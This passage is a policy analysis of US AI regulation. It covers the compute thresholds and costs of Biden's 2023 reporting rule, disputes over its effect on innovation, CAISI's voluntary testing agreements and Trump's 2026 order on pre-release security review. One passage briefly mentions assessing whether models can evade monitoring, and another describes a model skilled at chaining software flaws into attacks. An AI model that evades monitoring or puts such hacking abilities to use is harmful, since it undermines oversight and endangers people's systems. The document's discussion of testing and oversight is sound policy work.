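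The department also changed what it wanted to collect. It raised the minimum connection speed for a covered cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would exclude some slower clusters. But it dropped the words limiting the definition to a single data centre, so a well-connected cluster spread over several sites might now count. It left biological models for a separate survey.

The proposed questions also went further than the 2023 order. Besides the subjects Biden had listed, the department wanted "other information" about the safety and reliability of these models, or about anything that raised national security concerns. The introduction to the proposed rule attributes this category to section 4.2, but the order's text does not contain it. The proposal added that the department's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. The proposal is better evidence for critics who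 expected the duties to grow than anything in the order itself, because officials sought broader questions within a year of Biden signing it.

The department took comments until 11 October but had not made the rule final when Trump revoked the order, so nobody ever had to follow the quarterly timetable.

### How many models and companies were covered

No model publicly available in January 2025 is known to have crossed the main threshold. The first to cross it in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, the month after the revocation. Epoch AI could have missed an earlier one, because it can count only models that developers have announced and usually has to estimate their training compute. The Commerce Department similarly wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

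Some companies may still have had to report, because the duties covered computing clusters as well as planned and continuing training. xAI, for example, must have done much of the work on Grok-3 while the 2023 order was still in force. The Commerce Department thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and described all of them as "well-resourced technology companies". That range is surprisingly vague, given that the department had sent out a compulsory survey eight months earlier, but it may have been protecting companies' confidential answers.

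More models would have been covered over time if the threshold had stayed at 10^26. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 models above it by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The European Union uses a lower threshold, 10^25, to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. Computing power gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with less money. The Commerce Department expected more companies to be covered over time but said it might limit the increase by updating the thresholds, as Biden had instructed.

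### From hours to dollars

The department estimated that complying with its rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It did not put a dollar figure on those hours or explain how it reached the estimate.

If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's time. Engineers, security staff and lawyers would do the work. At an assumed $200 an hour, including overheads, the rule would cost $1 million a year in total, or about $67,000 per company.

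The cost of training a covered model is harder to estimate because developers rarely publish it. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that the training used 3.4 times 10^25 operations. If the training cost $30 million, a run of 10^26 operations at the same price per operation would cost about $90 million. Epoch AI's estimate has a wide margin of error, so the cost of that run could be from about $30 million to $270 million.

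The table compares one company's reporting costs with a $90 million training run. Each row changes an assumption that might be wrong.

| Assumptions | Hours per company | Yearly cost per company | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 companies, $200 an hour | 333 | $67,000 | 0.07% |
| 5 companies, $200 an hour | 1,000 | $200,000 | 0.2% |
| 15 companies, $200 an hour, ten times the estimated hours | 3,333 | $667,000 | 0.7% |
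| One company does all the work, $500 an hour | 5,000 | $2.5 million | 2.8% |

The department's estimate looks low. It works out to about 83 hours a quarter for each of 15 companies to describe its training plans and security, compile its test results and have lawyers check everything. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, reporting would cost less than 1% of a single training run, and a large developer also pays for researchers, failed experiments and the computing power that serves its customers. Most of these companies were testing their models anyway, so they would mainly be paying to write up the results.

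The paperwork was not onerous for the companies that the main threshold covered. Critics would need to show that the duties caused larger harms that a count of hours leaves out, such as leaked secrets or delayed releases. Section 4.2 did not require companies to delay releases, though a cautious company might have waited for its lawyers to finish.

Reporting could cost much more relative to training for biological models. At the same price for computing power, a training run of 10^23 operations would cost about $90,000, and 333 hours of reporting would add about three-quarters of that amount. That is almost certainly too high, because a small laboratory would have much less to describe than OpenAI, and the department's estimate did not cover biological models. Still, complaints about the burden on small developers are strongest for this part of the order, although the investors who made them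 mostly talked about general models and open source.

### Objections to the proposed rule

The trade associations that commented in the autumn of 2024 mainly wanted less frequent reports, a much milder objection than calling the whole reporting requirement onerous.

The department had invited suggestions on timing. It argued that quarterly notifications would keep officials up to date and that fixed dates would help companies plan. A company with nothing new to report could send a short message, so reporting four times a year rather than once or twice probably added little cost.

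The associations still had a good point. Training a large model can take months, and the most important test results tend to arrive shortly before release. A company could have reported when it started a large training run and again when it finished testing. Officials would then have received fewer reports and had a better chance of seeing the important ones in time.

Trade secrets are a more serious matter, because a rival would gain a lot from knowing what a company planned to train over the next six months or how much computing power it had. Developers usually keep even a model's total training compute secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) noted in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). When Anthropic disclosed some of these figures in December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that doing so would hurt the company competitively.

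The reports were confidential. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing the information they collect unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. That exception is broad, and a company might not trust every future president to use it sparingly.

The department itself worried about theft. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Until then, government records of this kind had mostly concerned defence suppliers' finances, staff and production. Now one office would hold the locations of the largest AI clusters, descriptions of how companies guarded their models, and test results showing which models might help someone make a biological weapon. A foreign intelligence service would have strong reason to try to steal these records. The department's estimate of hours doesn't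 account for this risk, although one serious breach could do far more damage than years of paperwork.

Secure storage would reduce the danger, which did not stop OpenAI and Google from later proposing to share similar information voluntarily.

The order did not define when a company had shown "an intent to develop" a model, or how easy a modification had to be before a harmless model counted as a dangerous one. The proposed rule resolved the first ambiguity by covering only plans for the next six months. It also counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, so companies could not halve their totals by counting them as one.

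But the rule made it unclear whether developers should add together the computing power used in different stages of training. The order counted all the computing power used to train a model, while the rule counted a training "run" and defined training to include later stages such as fine-tuning. Suppose a developer used 8 times 10^25 operations for the first stage and 4 times 10^25 for later ones. The model would exceed the order's threshold, but it would exceed the rule's only if the stages counted as one run. This was an irritation for the firms covered in 2024, since a large company can ask the department what it means. It would matter more to smaller developers if their models ever reached the threshold.

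### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, nearly two years after the revocation, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. He also said that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

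According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the total includes the later stages of training. A reply pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models exceeded 10^26.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Kaplan credited better algorithms. His data also show how much models can improve after the first stage of training, when they learn to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at prediction after that stage, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than its o3 model but scored lower on the index, at 137 compared with 149.

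For Anthropic, a threshold fixed at 10^26 would therefore have been an even lighter burden than the calculation above suggests. The company would have had to report its clusters and perhaps its largest models, but not most of its releases. This also makes the reports less useful, because officials would have received no reports under the main threshold about some of the world's most capable models. The threshold also favours efficient developers, since a company that trains an equally dangerous model with less computing power has less to report.

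Biden had told the Commerce Department to update the threshold, so officials could have responded. But in 2024 the department expected its updates to limit the number of companies covered, which implies raising the threshold. Kaplan's figures suggest that the department would have had to lower it to keep track of the most capable models. The investors' fears for start-ups had depended on a lower threshold, which looks more realistic now than it did in January 2025.

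McCandlish said that Anthropic had described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and that it had recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 since June 2026, according to 凤凰网. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believed it trained its models more efficiently.

In October 2026 David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The following month he said that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundredth of the compute the leading models used, and that the cost of complying could give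 richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

The strength of Sacks's objection depends on what companies would have to do. At the price used above, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $9 million, and reporting on the scale the Commerce Department expected in 2024 would add about $67,000, or 0.7%. That is ten times the share for a run of 10^26 operations, but few companies able to spend $9 million on a training run would abandon it over that. Audits or mandatory safety measures would cost more, which would strengthen his argument.

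Compute can still help regulators decide which models to examine first. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that regulators should use it to identify potentially risky models, require developers to notify them, and then examine the models more closely. It also recommended updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures. Anthropic now proposes looking at what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. Those measures are closer to the dangers that worried Biden's officials, but harder to use as a trigger for reporting, because no one knows whether a model qualifies until it has been trained and tested.

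## Whether the order held back innovation

The wider charge against the 2023 order was that even a report that cost little to file could do harm if it led investors to expect expensive rules. Analysts at free-market think tanks made this case more fully than most companies did. They argued that Biden's order had left businesses unsure what agencies would do next, pushed those agencies towards stricter rules, discouraged open models and protected large firms from small competitors.

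### The wider charge

The day after Trump signed the replacement order, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, restated its case against the 2023 order in *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025), calling it a "top-down, one-size-fits-all measure" that "threatened to stifle machine innovation and to invite regulatory capture". "One-size-fits-all" poorly describes reporting duties that applied to at most 15 companies. The warning about regulatory capture, which the investors had also given, is more serious.

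The R Street Institute's *Trump's New AI Executive Order Begins Undoing Biden's Bureaucratic Mess* complained that Biden had encouraged agencies to "think ambitiously" about regulating AI before Congress had passed any comprehensive law. Shortly before Trump took office, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A Trump 2.0 Agenda For Artificial Intelligence* explained how this could slow developers. Companies would first report the results of their safety assessments. Officials would then keep adding risks to assess, until the assessments became "a bureaucratic maze that will slow development cycles". The Competitive Enterprise Institute thought companies were better placed to decide how much testing a product needs, since they lose customers if it does harm. That incentive is weaker when the victims are not customers, as in a cyberattack.

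These are mostly predictions. Samuel Hammond, however, told the Washington Examiner that the order had already inhibited experimentation, though the article gives no example. In the same article, Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, said that agencies had "closed-door access" to the most powerful models and could press developers to change them before release. He cited Google's Gemini, which had produced historically inaccurate pictures of black Nazis. Gemini produced those pictures in February 2024, six months before the AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, which did not include Google.

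The argument about uncertainty has a sounder basis, because an investor who can't predict the rules may wait or demand a higher return. Two days after Biden signed the order, the law firm Choate told clients in *The White House Issues Executive Order on AI* (2023) that it was unclear what regulation, if any, would result. But Trump's revocation also created uncertainty, as Mintz noted, because companies did not know which existing requirements and guidance would survive.

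Research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives the critics some support. According to Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, studies have broadly found that the law probably hurt innovation. Venture funding fell, and some firms turned from radical new products to small improvements. But the GDPR imposes duties on firms of every size, while Biden's order imposed them on a handful.

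*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that rules need not hold innovation back. One of its examples is the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which firms test new products under supervision. Funding for participating firms rose by 15%, which shows that regulators can help young companies. But firms choose to join a sandbox, while the reporting duties in Biden's order were compulsory. The paper also cites a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, not AI, in which 57% of institutional investors said that clear regulation was the main thing that would help the market grow.

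### Investment and model releases

The most complete figures come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its investment data, from the research company Quid, cover private funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Calendar years suit this comparison because Biden signed the order near the end of 2023 and Trump revoked it near the start of 2025.

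The table's American investment figures come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, *AI Index Report 2025* and *AI Index Report 2026*. The last column counts "notable" models worldwide. Epoch AI selects these models for reasons such as technical advances or frequent citation.

| Year | Time under the order | US private AI investment | Growth on previous year | Newly funded US AI companies | Notable models worldwide |
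|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Last two months | $67.2 billion | 22.1% | 897 | 119 |
| 2024 | All year | $109.1 billion | 50.7% | 1,073 | 98 |
| 2025 | First 20 days | $285.9 billion | 160.2% | 1,953 | 95 |

American AI investment grew quickly under Biden's order, faster than in the year before, and more new companies found funding. The order therefore did not halt investment, but investment might have grown faster without it. Growth sped up after the revocation, as the order's critics would expect.

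Critics could find more support in the number of small deals, which the order should have reduced if it frightened start-up investors. Worldwide, Quid counted 2,945 funding deals of less than $50 million in 2023 and the same number in 2024. In 2025 the number rose by half, to 4,464. But these figures include countries where the order did not apply, and small deals had already fallen by 7% between 2022 and 2023, mostly before Biden signed it.

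Model releases are weaker evidence for the critics. The worldwide count of notable models fell by 21 in the year the order was in force and by another three after it was revoked. American institutions produced 61 notable models in 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Stanford report*, and 50 in 2025. Stanford HAI warns that the list is incomplete and that Epoch AI keeps adding older models to it. Counts for recent years may therefore be too low, since models need time to collect citations. The counts also don't measure how much the leading models improved.

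After the revocation, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, one measure of American strength in AI, fell by 80% in a single year, Stanford HAI reported in 2026. Biden had used the 2023 order to make it easier for them to get visas, but Trump was restricting immigration generally, so the fall should not be blamed on the repeal. The same caution applies to crediting the repeal with the investment boom of 2025.

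### Why the comparison cannot settle the question

Estimating the order's effect on investment requires knowing what investors would have done without it. The previous year is a poor guide, because demand for AI was rising so fast that investors had good reason to put in more money in 2024 whatever Biden did. Stanford HAI reported that in surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of respondents whose organisations regularly used generative AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

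Economists often deal with this problem by finding a similar place that the policy did not affect. The obvious comparison, with Europe, at first seems to support the order's critics. In 2024, while the order was in force, investment grew by 60% in Europe, slightly faster than in America. In 2025, after the revocation, it grew by only 7.2% in Europe but more than doubled in America.

But the European Union was introducing its much stricter AI Act in the same period, so Europe does not show what happens without regulation. Europe's investment totals are also small enough for one country to distort them. Swedish companies raised $4.3 billion in 2024 and less than $1 billion in 2025. Excluding Sweden, European investment grew by about 32% in 2025.

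The United States would still have been far ahead in AI funding, partly because of a few very large deals. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025 was nearly twice what all of Europe's AI companies raised that year. It is very unlikely that OpenAI's investors had been waiting for the reporting requirement to end, since complying would have cost the company a tiny fraction of that sum.

China is an even worse comparison. It has its own AI rules, and Stanford HAI cautions that private investment figures understate Chinese spending because they leave out state-backed funds. Those funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

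The data are also too rough to reveal a modest effect. If the order had reduced American investment in 2024 by 5%, investors would have spent about $114.8 billion without it, or $5.7 billion more than they did. But Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which changes the totals for earlier years. The growth rate that Stanford HAI gave for 2024 implies that Quid had raised its American figure for 2023 from $67.2 billion to about $72.4 billion, a revision almost as large as the hypothetical effect.

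Other events of January 2025 make the timing hard to interpret. Stargate's partners announced their plans the day after the revocation, but their first data centres were already under construction in Texas, DW reported. Sam Altman reportedly told Trump that he had launched the project because of the election result, according to AEI. This flattered Trump, and it credited his victory rather than the revocation. A week after the revocation, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and technology shares fell sharply. DeepSeek may have encouraged American companies to spend more, or made some investors doubt that the companies needed to.

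Nobody appears to have published an event study of how share prices responded to the 2023 order or its revocation. Such a study measures how far a company's shares move around an announcement, after allowing for movements in the whole market. It would be difficult to do well in this case. Trump revoked the order on a public holiday, when American stock markets were closed, and they reopened on the day of the Stargate announcement. Investors had also known since July 2024 that Trump intended to repeal the order, so prices could have adjusted long before he did. OpenAI, Anthropic and most AI start-ups had no publicly traded shares.

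*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) comes closer than most research to showing whether the order held back innovation. It links news about AI risks to share returns, and finds that coverage of those risks peaked mainly around policy developments. These included American executive orders, but also the EU's AI Act, state laws and companies' voluntary commitments, so the study does not isolate the effect of Biden's order.

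Researchers could survey managers about whether the order had changed their plans, although those who wanted it repealed would have had reason to exaggerate. Neither AEI nor the R Street Institute cited such a survey.

### Start-ups and the fear of capture

If the order hurt small developers, some of them should have delayed a product, changed a model or given up. The closest to direct testimony is a statement by Esube Bekele, who oversaw AI investments at In-Q-Tel, a fund that backs technology companies for American intelligence agencies. He told a conference in December 2023 that start-ups feared the order would be too burdensome for them to survive, according to The Washington Times (2024).

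Bekele was well placed to hear such worries and was not campaigning for repeal. But he was describing what companies feared within weeks of the signing, before the Commerce Department had sent out its first survey. The start-up group Engine was less alarmed about the direct effects. Its *What's in the AI executive order* told members that the compute thresholds "don't come anywhere near directly impacting startups". Engine worried instead about restrictions on open source and about regulatory capture. In May 2024, *Policy Weekly*, a newsletter from Carta, which sells software to start-ups, described the order as primarily about how federal agencies use AI.

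AEI, the R Street Institute and Hammond did not name a start-up or model that the order had delayed, changed or stopped. This doesn't prove that there were none, because a company that never finds an investor leaves little public record. Still, the order's opponents campaigned against it for more than a year and had a strong reason to publicise a good example.

Money flowed to large AI companies about as quickly after the order was revoked as it had while the order was in force. The average private AI deal worldwide grew by 44% in 2024, to $45.4 million, and by another 46% in 2025. The number of deals above $1 billion rose from nine to 15 in 2024, and to 28 in 2025. If capture had taken hold under the order, the shift towards the largest firms should have eased after the revocation. The high cost of chips and data centres explains the trend better than the order's reporting duties do.

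Large firms could still have used their influence to shape later rules, and deal sizes would not show this. Any administration that consults the biggest developers, including Trump's, runs that risk.

### What happened to open models

Developers of open models had a more specific reason to worry. Biden had requested a study from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and for the nine months until the agency answered, nobody could be sure that the government would continue to let developers publish the weights of powerful models.

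NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and published its conclusions on 30 July. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), found insufficient evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. NTIA therefore recommended in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* that the government not restrict open weights "at this time".

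NTIA's reasoning was close to the investors'. Like Martin Casado, it focused on marginal risk, which it assessed by comparing open models with closed ones and other existing technology. It found that open weights allow people with fewer resources to take part in AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers and let users keep their data private. It also took the dangers seriously, including the risk that users would remove a model's safeguards.

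NTIA wanted the government to watch for these dangers instead. Officials would collect evidence about what models can do, measure how long open models take to match the best closed ones, and decide in advance which warning signs should lead to a change of policy. The delay between closed and open models matters because officials could use it to decide what to do if a closed model turned out to be good at helping people make weapons.

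The study did not produce the ban that critics may have expected. NTIA (2024) presented its recommendations as support for open models and said they would promote innovation. Meta had released the weights of Llama 3.1, its largest open model at the time, a week earlier, so waiting for the study had not stopped one of the most important open developers. Smaller developers were also active, and uploads to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, tripled between 2023 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Most of the uploaded models are far less capable than Llama, though, and it is impossible to tell from the total whether a particular laboratory decided to keep a powerful model closed.

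NTIA still gave the critics some reason to worry, because it kept open the possibility of restricting some models later and suggested that the government might compel audits and disclosures "if appropriate". An investor deciding in August 2024 whether to back an open-model company could be confident about the rules for that year, but not for the next five years.

### The rules that might have followed

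The case against the order therefore depends mainly on what Biden's officials, or their successors, would have done next. Some evidence supported the critics' forecast. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule allowed broader questions than the order listed, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute noted that NIST was adding procedures for assessing AI's impact to its guidance. If Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election, the department would probably have finished its rule, and officials would have had a permanent system to build on.

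NTIA's decision on open models suggests the opposite. It was the clearest case in which Biden's officials had to choose whether to restrict powerful models, and they chose not to. Licensing would also have been a much larger step than reporting. It would have needed firmer legal authority than the Defense Production Act, probably from a Congress that had not passed any major AI law.

Reporting requirements would plausibly have expanded under Harris, but there is much less reason to think they would have become a system of permits. Even the expectation of more reporting could have affected investment before 2025. But investors could also expect a Republican president to cancel the order, which should have limited how much the prospect of stricter rules discouraged them.

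Some critics thought the danger of regulatory capture remained after the revocation. When Trump published his AI Action Plan in July 2025, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI Action Plan* objected to "strategic guidance" from the White House and mandates from the Department of Homeland Security. It urged him to dismantle the "regulatory scaffolding" that makes capture possible and to get the government out of AI as far as possible.

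## Whether voluntary cooperation could replace the reporting duties

The case for getting the government out of AI assumes that developers will test their models and act on the results without a legal duty to do so. Just after the revocation, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, told IAPP that the industry had been asking for lighter regulation while arguing that companies could adopt many principles of good practice voluntarily. He said the country was now "in the middle of a live experiment to see if this is true". He expected the repeal to encourage companies to pause their safety measures and perhaps to resist working with safety institutes around the world.

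Nearly two years later, more American developers work with the government's testers than in January 2025, so his forecast about safety institutes was wrong, at least for the United States. It is harder to say whether companies have become less careful. Anthropic loosened a core safety commitment in February 2026, but two months later it held back a model with dangerous hacking abilities. The period was also an imperfect test of voluntary cooperation, because companies were never left entirely to their own judgment. California passed a law on frontier AI, the European Union was introducing its AI Act, and by the summer of 2026 the White House was pressing developers to delay releases.

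### Testing agreements under the AI Safety Institute and its successor

The most important voluntary arrangement predates the revocation. On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute would study the risks with the companies and suggest improvements, together with its British counterpart. NIST described this work as building on the 2023 order and the voluntary pledges. But each company had signed its own memorandum of understanding, so the agreements survived Trump's revocation of the order.

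They also survived the institute's change of name. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", but he kept most of its work. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assess foreign models.

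Lutnick's plan gave the industry much of what it had asked for that March. CAISI became companies' main point of contact in the government, similar to the "front door" OpenAI had proposed. Lutnick also told CAISI to resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, as the 14 trade associations had wanted.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on advanced models not yet available to the public. Developers often supplied versions with fewer or no safeguards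 so that testers could see what the underlying model could do.

For testing, voluntary cooperation gave officials more than Biden's reporting duties would have. The 2023 order gave them only a company's own account of its tests, whereas CAISI can run the tests itself. Developers may also be more willing to give a model without safeguards to a partner than to a regulator that might use the results against them.

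NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations took place before a model's release, or whether any developer changed or delayed a model because of them. The agreements cover only the companies that sign them, whereas the 2023 order applied to every company above its thresholds. Five developers are known to have signed, and Meta and Amazon are not among them. NIST's announcement does not mention the other subjects companies had to report on under the order, such as future training plans, the protection of model weights and the location of computing clusters.

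### Claude Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Earlier models could find such flaws but struggled to work out whether an attacker could use them. Mythos could combine several previously unknown flaws into a sophisticated attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws.

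Anthropic decided not to release Mythos widely. It shared the model with the government and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, with a small group of technology and financial companies whose software much of the internet depends on. No American law required this, so the decision is the best single piece of evidence that a developer will act responsibly without being legally required to.

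The White House then reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more firms access to its model, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Kahn (2026) called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, but officials did not examine its release as closely. A company in Anthropic's position had good reason to want one written procedure for all companies.

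Trump's advisers disagreed about what that procedure should be. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests. CAISI was one candidate, but Kahn noted that its experts did not necessarily have the security agencies' skill in cyber operations or access to classified information.

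The draft order that the White House showed to companies on 19 May was milder than Hassett's suggestion. Under the text quoted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), developers could choose to give national security agencies access to their most capable models for "up to 90 days" before sharing them with other trusted partners. SiliconANGLE described the period as "at least 90 days", which would have been a much heavier demand. The draft also ruled out compulsory licensing.

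Kahn reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated they supported it. OpenAI's support was no surprise, since it had asked for voluntary federal testing in March 2025. At that time it also wanted protection from state laws, but by May 2026 it was campaigning for state-level regulation with the White House's approval, according to Semafor.

Some of Trump's supporters wanted him to go further. More than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter that week asking him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. A Future of Life Institute poll found that 79% of Republican voters favoured testing before release, and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so its poll deserves some caution, but the letter shows that the accelerationists did not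 speak for all of Trump's coalition.

Trump had planned to sign the order on Thursday 21 May, with technology executives around him, but he called off the event a few hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, had called him that day to object. Sacks had attended official briefings on the order earlier in the week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had also spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor's sources said the three men had persuaded the White House to cancel, with help from accelerationists on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's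 office. Musk denies having influenced the decision.

It is unclear how much the calls mattered. One of Axios' sources said the delay was mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, added that Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had all said they could not attend the ceremony, which reportedly played a part in Trump's decision. These accounts could all be partly true. Lennett attributed the remark that the order was "just something doomers wanted" to Sacks, but it came from an unnamed source in the Axios article.

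Opposing the draft was also different from opposing testing. Musk's xAI had signed its agreement with CAISI only 16 days earlier. Axios found technology companies "broadly supportive" of testing, though one industry source couldn't see why the Treasury Department should have a leading role in finding security flaws. Companies also wanted to know whether they could still share a model with allied governments for safety tests while American officials were examining it.

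### Why Sacks distrusted a voluntary review

According to the Politico report that Kahn cited, Sacks objected that voluntary review would work like a licence in practice and slow down releases, and he feared that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

Voluntary review could become a licensing requirement in practice without any change in the law. If the largest developers all submit their models, a smaller company that skips the review may have to explain to customers, or to a court after an accident, why it left out a step its competitors took. It may also worry about displeasing officials who award contracts and control exports. These pressures could eventually lead it to wait for the review too.

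Ropes & Gray, a law firm with no obvious stake in the dispute, gave its clients a similar warning about the order Trump later signed. It thought that voluntary systems with many participants tend to become the standard for judging whether a company has been careful. It also saw a problem with the secret criteria for which models the review covers, because a developer may be unable to tell in advance whether its model qualifies.

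Sacks's worry about a later administration is also reasonable. Designing tests and hiring staff to run them takes time, and a president who inherits a working system can try to make it mandatory. The order's ban on licensing offers limited protection, because a later president could revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. But that president would still need legal authority to compel companies, and the dispute over the Defense Production Act suggests that such authority might be hard to find. Cancelling the order would not have removed the danger either, since CAISI already had tests and staff.

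Voluntary review is useful only when developers are under some pressure to take part, which is a problem for Sacks's position. If careless developers can refuse without consequence, officials will learn mainly about the careful ones. Sacks could reply that the government does not need to see models before their release, and that criminal law and ordinary competition are enough. That would be consistent, but he would have to give up the argument that voluntary cooperation can replace a legal duty.

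### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June, 12 days after cancelling the ceremony. The revision cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had asked for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. BGR found only one other notable change, a formal role for the Commerce Secretary.

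The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mostly with defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. Trump told officials to develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model qualifies while still building it, give the government early access if it does, and help choose the trusted partners who receive it next. Those partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

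The order's text allows up to 30 days for the review before the developer shares the model with trusted partners. Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026) instead described the review as lasting up to a month before public release. If a developer gave officials a model on 1 June and used the whole period, its partners would receive it on 1 July, and the public would probably wait longer. Under the May draft, the partners could have waited until 30 August.

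The shorter period partly addressed Sacks's complaint that releases would slow, but not his fear that review would become compulsory. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump had signed "practically the same document". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had opposed Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, called the order a win for "the military-industrial complex" and described voluntarism as a "continuing fiction". Senator Bernie Sanders made the opposite complaint, that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

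Trump presented the order as a continuation of his earlier policy, taking credit in its opening section for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers. NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, said the association had "celebrated" the revocation and that Biden's order would have slowed innovation to "the speed of the federal bureaucracy". He expected Trump to apply the new order lightly, but thought future administrations might use it to pressure companies politically, as he said earlier ones had done over social media. He feared that the framework would "not remain voluntary" unless Congress acted.

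CCIA did not share this worry. It particularly liked the voluntary framework and the promises to protect companies' confidential information and intellectual property. In 2024 it had accepted the aims of Biden's reporting rule and asked only for fewer reports, so it has fairly consistently wanted to cooperate on terms that suit its members. TechNet, which had praised both Biden's order and the Trump order that replaced it, also praised this one for its "close partnership between government and industry".

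NetChoice has also been consistent. It saw a danger in both Biden's order, which compelled companies to report, and Trump's, which did not compel them to do anything. Its main concern seems to be that officials will get used to supervising AI developers, whatever the legal form, which would also explain why it applauded the revocation in January 2025.

### Why accelerationists were complaining by July

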